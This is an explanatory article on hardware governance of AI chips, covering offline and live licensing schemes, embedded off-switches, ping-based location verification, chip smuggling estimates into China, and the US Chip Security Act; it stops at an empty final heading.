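# "Phone home" AI chips: hardware that must check in with a licensor or verifier

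## What it means for an AI chip to phone home

An AI chip phones home when the chip, or the firmware that starts and controls it, exchanges messages at intervals with an outside party. Engineers have long used this informal phrase for stolen laptops that report their position, photocopiers that send usage figures to a service company, and programs that contact their vendor's server. In AI policy, it refers to proposals to enforce export controls, and possibly international agreements on AI, through the specialised data-centre processors that developers use to train and run large models.

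Subscription software is the closest everyday comparison. A drawing program on an annual subscription periodically contacts its vendor's server, which renews the program's authorisation if the customer has paid. If no renewal arrives, because the subscription has lapsed or the computer has been offline too long, the program switches to a trial mode or stops opening. The whole program is still on the customer's disk, but the customer lacks current permission to run it. Some hardware makers already sell functions this way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor features.

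An operating licence for an AI chip would be a digitally signed, limited permission to compute. Without it, the chip would not run, or would run very slowly. This licence would be separate from the export licence, the government permit that a seller may need before shipping the chip abroad.

### Three designs under one name

In the strict version, a live check-in, the chip contacts a licensor (a manufacturer, a regulator or several bodies jointly) and keeps running only if it receives a valid answer. Sastry and colleagues describe something close to this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with modified chips that could show a regulator remotely that they are operating legitimately and would stop working if they were not. A licensor can withdraw permission within one check-in interval, but a broken network link or an outage at the licensor has the same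 effect on the chip as a revoked licence.

Offline licensing works without a network connection to the licensor. The licensor signs a file that permits a set amount of computation or a set period of use, and the chip checks the file itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an air-gapped site, which is physically disconnected from outside networks, where the licence arrives on a physical drive. Designers can choose what happens when the licence expires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip then drops to 1% of its performance.

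Descriptions differ on how much power an offline licence gives the licensor. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that offline licensing does not imply a capability for remote shutdown at will. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a licence requirement for general use "effectively a remote off-switch". The two descriptions are compatible because the licensor can stop a chip only after a delay. It cannot shut down a chip whose licence is still valid, but it can decline to issue the next licence, and the chip then stops when the current one runs out. This delay is shorter with a one-week licence than with a one-year licence, which makes the one-week licence much closer to a kill switch.

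A check-in can also just report information. Missing this kind of check-in does not stop the chip, though people may later open an investigation or refuse the next sale. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia has built an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. The Chip Security Act, a US bill outlined in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, lists periodic server check-ins among its possible mechanisms.

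Strictly, only the live check-in is phoning home, because the chip sends a message and its operation depends on the reply. The reporting design phones home in the looser sense engineers use for laptops and photocopiers. Offline licensing is often called phoning home because an outside party still decides whether the chip keeps working, but the term is inaccurate because no message has to leave the building. A licensor could also combine designs, for instance by issuing the next offline licence only to an operator whose chips have reported an acceptable location.

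### Why the point of sale is not enough

US export controls on AI chips take effect when a chip is sold or shipped. The exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CNAS, a think tank, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one case CNAS recounts, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

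Officials see very little of what happens to chips after they are sold. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist, a former engineer who works on technology policy, told Reuters. Ansari likewise points out that the rules depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale, but provide no way to do so. The problem is current. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), from December, covers five federal prosecutions involving outwardly legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Two months earlier, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own due diligence (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

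In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts for more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, because somebody must divert each chip from a lawful supply chain and somebody must then pass it on to a user in China. For diversion, the researchers compiled alleged cases totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations. They reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling,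 using 25% as their central guess for the share detected. For resale, they multiplied the number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who use no middleman. They ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input, and combined the two results, giving diversion more weight.

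| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The lower end of the combined range deserves some caution. Averaging the two simulations in itself narrows the interval, which makes the combined lower bound higher than that of either simulation. The detection rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but they only weakly support the result because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch adopted much of the CNAS resale model.

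Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch's list. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to the press account that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. Even a check-in that only reported information would help to settle whether they are in China. It would not stop Chinese customers from renting computing power in data centres abroad, which US rules generally permit and Epoch leaves out of its count.

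### The parts of a scheme

All three designs depend on digital signatures. A signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character has changed, so a valid signature shows who issued the message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not hide the message's contents.

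Manufacturers already sign firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. At power-up, a procedure called secure boot checks that signature, and the chip does not start if the check fails. A licensing scheme needs this protection because the firmware may contain the code that checks the licence, and an owner who could load different firmware could leave that code out.

The keys and the checks belong in a security module, a protected part of the chip or board. O'Gara and colleagues favour a separate component because flaws in the main processor are then less likely to expose the keys, and because a small, simple device tends to have fewer hidden weaknesses. They also warn that a module can process corrupted input correctly and still produce an untrustworthy result.

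Licensing and attestation both rely on digital signatures, but they require protecting different keys. With a licence, the licensor signs and the chip checks the signature, for which it needs only the licensor's public key. That key doesn't have to be secret, but it must sit in memory that the owner cannot change. Otherwise the owner could substitute another key and sign their own licences. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, and a verifier checks the statement against a register of public keys. The chip's private key must stay secret, because an owner who copied it could have a different machine answer in the chip's place. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer chips that generate their own key pair, so that no outside copy of the private key exists.

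Much of this is already on the market. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips verify their firmware and block a return to older versions, and the H100 has a trusted execution environment, an isolated region that protects data during processing and can support attestation. But CNAS notes that Nvidia designed these features for confidential computing and excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats they cover. A smuggler with physical access to the chip could attempt such attacks.

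### The CNAS architecture

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers combined these parts into one proposal in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would carry a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The summary describes the licence as a "periodically renewed license key" from the manufacturer or a regulator, and compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A licensor might withhold renewal from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or who refused a legally required verification.

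The firmware condition may matter as much as the licence. Attackers will find flaws in any such system, and an owner who profits from a flaw has no reason to install the patch. Under the CNAS design, the owner must install the patch or lose use of the chip.

Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a form of verification in which the user makes a claim, such as how much computation a training run consumed, and the trusted execution environment lets another party check the claim without seeing the user's sensitive data. They reject secret monitoring and insecure "back doors", and they would apply the mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, leaving most consumer hardware alone. They concede that governments would still need a way to track who owns the chips and, in some settings, inspectors to look for tampering.

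How strong the module must be depends on who is attacking it. The full CNAS report, as quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, distinguishes three settings. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. An "adversary" is anyone trying to defeat the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a rule.

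The proposed rollout would strengthen protection in stages. Exporters could begin with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. James Petrie develops this approach in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a lasting mark. Later generations of chips would move towards tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

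Tamper evidence suits the covert setting. A data-centre company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has good reason to fear an inspector finding a broken seal. That deterrent is weaker once the chips are in China, because selling them there is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes, and a US inspector is unlikely to visit. For chips already smuggled there, the scheme has to withstand something close to the open setting, which is the hardest to engineer for.

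CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of dedicated technical work. Ansari cites the full report for a further four years after development until enough of the chips in use have the feature, which makes five and a half to eight years in total from when chip firms commit to the work. In April 2026, more than two years after the CNAS proposal, Ansari still placed renewable chip licences that could resist a determined state in his research and development category, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

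## How a chip licence is issued, checked and renewed

Two reports from January 2024 proposed offline licensing for AI chips. One was the CNAS proposal. The other was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, which looked for technical features that might exempt a chip from export controls. As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, the RAND scheme has three parts: a licence that allows a certain amount of work, a meter that records the work done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

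Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms without specifying any one design in detail. Petrie specified one later in 2024. He wanted the simplest scheme that existing chips could run after a firmware update. It also had to cause approved owners little trouble and be easy to move to stronger hardware later.

### What the licence contains and who issues it

Petrie's licence is a small file containing one chip's ID, the licence's own ID, the number of clock cycles allowed, and the regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the timing signal that drives the chip's circuits.

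Instead of clock cycles, a meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, among other things listed by Kulp and colleagues. Some of these help to tell one kind of work from another. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, points to a model spread over many processors. Petrie chose clock cycles because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. Cycles track running time closely, every AI chip can count them, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing, so at the same clock speed, an hour of weather forecasting uses as much of the licence as an hour of training a language model.

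To obtain licences, the owner collects the chips' IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The application can also cover who owns the chips, what they are for and where they are. If the regulator approves, it signs the licence files, and the manufacturer can distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let manufacturers make the decision, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer. Each chip needs its own file, so a site with 100,000 chips and week-long licences would need more than 14,000 new files a day. Software would have to handle this volume, and O'Gara and colleagues list operation at this scale among the open research questions.

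The file does not prove where the chip is. A smuggler whose front company still had the regulator's approval could keep applying for licences and forward them to the chips' real location. Petrie accepts that smuggled chips would run on licences obtained through false applications, and he relies on unannounced inspections to expose them. If an inspection finds chips missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them. Timed location checks could provide similar evidence remotely.

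### From start-up to halt

After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and makes four checks:

- The chip ID in the licence matches the chip's own ID.
- The licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a reasonable number, for instance not a negative one.
- The signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which sits inside the signed firmware.

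If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a new licence and does not compute. If one passes, the chip marks the licence as used by storing its ID in secure memory, then adds the allowance to its meter. It follows this order because a chip that added the allowance first could lose power before marking the licence as used.

From then on the chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. An owner who has loaded several licences in advance should notice little or no interruption.

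A chip that is switched off loses whatever remains of its current licence. To keep the remainder, it would need spare memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot, and Petrie does not assume that existing chips have any.

### What each safeguard prevents

With secure boot alone, an owner can still run an older, properly signed release from before the licence check existed. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that sets the lowest firmware version the chip will accept and can only go up. The factory can raise the counter on new chips. On chips already sold, the owner has to raise it when installing the update, and Petrie would ask for attestation that this has happened. If a release is faulty, a chip can keep running it indefinitely as long as its counter still permits that release.

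The record of used licence IDs stops an owner from using the same licence twice, as long as nobody can alter the record from outside. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite, so Petrie prefers eFuses, which the chip can blow once and never restore. The chip ID in the file stops an owner from using one licence to unlock many chips, as long as owners cannot change a chip's ID.

Stockpiling is harder to deal with because every stockpiled licence is genuine. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. This weakens one attraction of offline licensing, since staff at an air-gapped site would then have to carry signed reports out as well as licences in.

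A leaked signing key would defeat the scheme, because anyone who had it could produce licences that every chip accepts. Petrie suggests that each licence should require signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key needs equal protection.

Physical interference with the meter or the halting mechanism remains the weak point. Several meters that check one another would make it harder, provided that a mismatch is penalised, for example by loss of the remaining allowance. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only scheme is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

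He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He compared this with Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which were probably harder to build because they had to distinguish one workload from another. The H100's public documentation implies that the chip has the essential security features, but it is unclear how much secure memory is free for recording used licences, and the amount matters a good deal.

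### How long should a licence last?

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz completes 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

A regulator might want every licence to be that short, but the fuses limit how many licences a chip can use in its lifetime. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are free. A chip that can record 100 used licences needs each one to run for about 18 days if it is to last five years. If it can record only 30, each licence has to run for about two months.

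| Cycles per licence | Running time at 1.7 GHz | Time until 100 records are full | Running time from four stored licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^15 | 6.8 days | 1.9 years | 27 days |
| 2.7 × 10^15 | 18 days | 5 years | 73 days |

The last column applies both when the regulator refuses to renew and when an outage, such as a fire at its office, stops it from issuing licences. In either case, a chip with four of the smaller licences in memory can run for another 27 days, on top of whatever is left of the licence in use. No choice of licence size can shorten this period for a refused owner without also shortening it for an honest owner, because the chip cannot distinguish a refused licence from a late one. Whoever specifies the scheme has to decide how long an outage lawful users must be able to survive, and accept that a smuggler gets the same grace period.

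Restarts use up records faster. A chip with 18-day licences that loses power once a week gets only seven days from each licence and fills its 100 records in less than two years.

These figures are all running time, not calendar time. At 1.2 GHz, the 6.8-day licence lasts 9.6 days. A chip uses none of its licence while switched off, and since Petrie's file has no expiry date, unused licences stay valid. A chip could spend three months in a smuggler's warehouse with four licences in memory and still be able to run for 27 days. A calendar deadline would fix this, but it would require a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps time without mains power.

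### Live and offline renewal compared

The debate over whether a chip licence needs a live connection predates both January 2024 reports. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, June 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that AI hardware disable itself unless it received a periodic "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold the signal if an owner refused an audit or could not document how the hardware had changed hands.

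A commenter under the post objected that "dialing home" would make large systems unusable wherever they had to be air-gapped, such as those handling classified data or sensitive personal records. Someone replied that the driver, the software through which a computer operates the processor, need not send a message anywhere and "just needs a token." Another commenter sketched a signed licence file stating the hardware's ID and how long the licence was valid, with a licence server that could run inside the air-gapped network. Petrie later specified a similar scheme that limits licences by clock cycles instead of time.

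The token solves the connection problem, but it does not address the first commenter's other objection, that whoever controls approval can shut down any critical infrastructure that depends on the chips.

Petrie also describes an arrangement between live and offline renewal, for chips without secure memory to record used licences. At each start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data. The owner passes it to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip can then run a set number of operations before it must make a new request. An old reply does not match a new request, so the chip does not need to record which licences it has used.

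| | Live check-in | Fresh request at start-up | Offline licence file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | A working link at every interval | A message out and a reply back, which the owner can carry by hand | Delivery in one direction, on any medium |
| Speed of revocation | One check-in interval | When the allowance runs out or the chip restarts | When all stored licences run out |
| Effect of a licensor outage | Chips stop after one interval | Chips stop if they restart or run out | None until stored licences run out |
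| Information sent | At least the chip's identity, its network address and the times it is on | The request, and enough to identify an approved chip | Chip IDs and the application, plus attestation if the regulator wants to limit stockpiling |

Requiring a fresh request at each start-up makes it impossible to stockpile licences for later start-ups. But it also means that after a power cut, every chip in a data centre restarts without permission to run, however reliable its owner has been, and all of them need replies at once. If the network link is also down, the site stays idle until someone can deliver the requests another way. Stored licences are therefore safer for a hospital or a power grid operator. A regulator that expects chips to go missing would probably prefer fresh requests.

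### Licence servers already in use

Nvidia's commercial licensing system for virtual GPU software covers most of this range. The software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a graphics processor. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, each virtual machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts. The loan lasts one day by default, but an administrator can set it anywhere from ten minutes to seven days. After start-up, the machine can lose contact with the licence server for up to a day before it warns the user that the licence has expired.

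A machine that never obtains a licence slows down in stages. It runs at full performance for the first 20 minutes. After that, the software caps the display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its processors. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. Performance returns once the machine gets a licence, although some programs may need a restart.

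Customers can use a cloud licence server hosted on Nvidia's portal or run an on-premises server in their own data centre. The on-premises server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads the licences from the portal and uploads them by hand. Up to nine on-premises servers can back one another up. Since release 3.4 of the system, the file that supplies an on-premises server has been valid for three years. For a computer with no network connection, Nvidia offers a licence file that the administrator installs on the machine. In its FAQ, Nvidia describes the cloud server as simpler to set up and the on-premises server as suited to firms whose policies require licences to stay in their own buildings.

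The administration of chip licensing is already routine, since companies issue, renew and return time-limited processor licences both online and offline. These licences are a much weaker precedent for security. Nvidia enforces them through software, and for some products only through the contract. The customer sets the renewal interval. By default, the server identifies a virtual machine by its network card's address rather than by a chip ID that nobody can alter. An unlicensed machine starts at full performance, whereas Petrie's chip would not compute at all without a licence. These choices suit a company whose customers mostly intend to pay, but a three-year licence file would do little to stop smugglers.

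### Spreading the check across the chip

A firmware scheme can have single points of failure, and an expert with physical access to the chip may need to defeat only one of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes building thousands of separate licence checks into the processor itself. Each check is a small circuit called a security block. It controls a minor but essential operation, such as part of the chip's addition logic or routing data left or right, and performs it only while it has an allowance.

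Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to the licensor, probably through the chip's owner. The licensor returns a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and adds to its allowance of operations, which falls by one with each operation it permits and resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. This is the same start-up request as in the 2024 design, but thousands of blocks each make their own. The main version needs no fuses to record old licences, and its circuit contains only the licensor's public key, so there is no secret for an attacker to extract.

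Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The extra circuits make the chip more resistant to physical attack. Defeating a few blocks gains an attacker nothing, because the rest still prevent operations that the chip needs. Each block's security circuitry can also be placed so close to the logic it controls that tampering risks ruining both. Designers could mix blocks that use different cryptographic methods, so that one mathematical weakness would not unlock them all. Petrie mainly aims to stop a covert project with about a billion dollars to spend from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats defending against a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal.

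The design gives up the one-way delivery that makes offline licences convenient for air-gapped sites. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that an operator who loses the network has time to restore it or carry the messages on a drive. He estimates the outgoing data at roughly 10 kilobytes. That fits a chip with several hundred blocks, since each nonce takes 16 bytes, but 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that secure sites may worry about what else could leave with this data. The worry is reasonable, because a random number looks exactly like encrypted data. Losing the licensor's key would also be far more serious than with firmware, which a manufacturer can replace. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie calls for encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

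Embedded off-switches exist only as a design on paper. Petrie gives circuit sizes and analyses possible attacks, but reports no test chip. Developing the off-switches would require the cooperation of the companies that design AI processors, and like other new hardware, they would take years to reach data centres. They cannot be added to a finished chip, so the processors that data centres already own can be licensed only through firmware.

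## How a chip can show where it is

A licence file does not prove where a chip is, so a regulator that wants to catch diverted chips remotely needs evidence of location that does not come from the owner's paperwork.

A GPS receiver can fix a position to within 3 to 100 metres. But satellite signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and faking them can cost as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres, but they are insecure public infrastructure, and the chip would typically need an added antenna. Brass and Aarne preferred to measure how long a message takes to reach the chip and return. This locates the chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake and probably requires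 no new hardware.

### Timing a signed reply

Engineers call a short message that measures how quickly a computer answers a "ping", hence the name ping-based location verification. The verifier needs landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of them in data centres around the world. One check has four steps:

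1. The landmark generates a random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the register of public keys.
4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip rather than from another computer nearer the landmark. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark measures the delay with its own clock, so changing the time on the server that holds the chip doesn't affect the result.

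The signal has to travel out and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there on either assumption, though it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta.

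| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at light speed | Rules out mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only on the fibre assumption |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the fibre distance limit, which makes the limit looser but still correct. Replies to several landmarks narrow the location, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

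Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China on the fibre assumption, a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a landmark in the same city within 1.4 ms, including signing time. A scheme that covers countries next to China therefore needs landmarks close to the chips.

### Slow replies and silence

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little about where it is. Congestion, a roundabout route or a busy server can delay a message, so even a chip in the building next door may take 40 ms to answer. With a reply that slow, the chip could be in China or where it should be. The verifier can try again, perhaps from a nearer landmark, but does not yet have grounds to accuse anyone.

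For this reason, Brass and Aarne separate two tasks. Locating a chip that could be anywhere in the world is difficult, and they list unsolved problems with it. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier, because a single reply is enough if it arrives fast enough. They thought this second capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

Verifiers can get a more precise estimate by comparing a reply with the usual delays on the same route, but that estimate depends on normal network conditions. IAPS warns that moderately and highly capable adversaries could cause a timing scheme to give false results. The light-speed limit holds under any network conditions, provided that the landmark is trustworthy and the chip's private key has stayed inside the chip. Otherwise, even a fast reply is no evidence of the chip's location. Brass and Aarne judged that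 combining timing with a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state attackers.

A smuggler may not need to deceive the verifier, however. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a chip can answer only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Smugglers can divert chips in transit without the checks detecting it, and can keep them offline afterwards. The verifier then knows only that the chip has not answered. That can still be useful if a register shows where the chip should be and when it should have answered, and if someone is responsible for following up.

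### Cost and the first deployments

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype of location verification already works on Nvidia's H100. They put the cost of developing firmware at under $1 million and the cost of a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to the 2024 IAPS report, although its summary says that a software-only solution would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A cautious planner would budget for the higher figures, but even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million exported chips, is only $12.50 per chip a year.

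In December 2025 Nvidia announced opt-in software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for managing fleets of data-centre chips. Its location feature estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the wider compliance overhaul departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

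Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors; Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. It also relays a report that the tool's signed self-reporting works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, it would not work on the many older H100s abroad.

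### Pings or inspectors?

The alternative to timing is physical inspection. An inspector can find chips that are switched off or disconnected, and can ask who uses them. But inspectors can be deceived. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the allegations in the Supermicro indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the conspirators had replaced them with non-working replicas carrying manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

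A replica chip with a convincing serial number sticker still cannot sign a cryptographic challenge. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors check that equipment runs, and they mention attestation from a powered-on chip as a stronger but slower test than reading serial numbers. Pings also work well before inspections, because they can help identify which sites to visit.

BIS could also require an owner to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within perhaps 24 to 48 hours, too little time to retrieve it quietly from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty processors. In one fleet of 1,056 processors, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

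In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared these methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections passed. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate returned chips as highly effective.

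| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four criteria? | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | High | Yes | Chip must be installed and online |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
| Random return of a chip | High | No | Owners can swap serial numbers or send replicas |
| Live or recorded video | Medium | No | Owners can stage or synthesise the footage |

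The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Feldgoise says in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is a good argument for starting with pings, although the result comes from a model, not a trial. Inspectors are still needed, since somebody has to establish why a chip failed its check.

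CSET is more reserved overall. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and says that the shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but some data centres in Singapore are less than 20 miles from others in Johor, just across the Malaysian border.

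A ping also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its reply would take the same time in both cases. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, make this gap matter more because enforcing them requires checks on customers.

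CSET would let companies choose their own method during a testing period, after which BIS could mandate whichever method worked best. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers. Nvidia's arrangement lacks that independence because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that check them, and a seller has an obvious reason not to look too closely at a large customer.

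### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for high-performance chips in two export-control categories. CSIS notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but it must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic on-site audits qualify. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking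 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists company attestations and ping-based signals as options. The bill therefore does not mandate phoning home, since an air-gapped data centre could comply through audits.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can prepare. The Supermicro allegations support this objection. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version, although Commerce could act sooner.

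A clause in an earlier version of the bill stops Commerce from using the law to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from building one or Congress from requiring one in another law. Campaigners for the bill overstate this protection when they say the bill forbids kill switches. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause, under which nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing ties a device's operation to a permitted area.) The committee's text is newer than the quoted version, and whether the protection remains depends on the wording that Congress finally adopts.

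That wording was still under negotiation in early December 2026. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Is it feasible?

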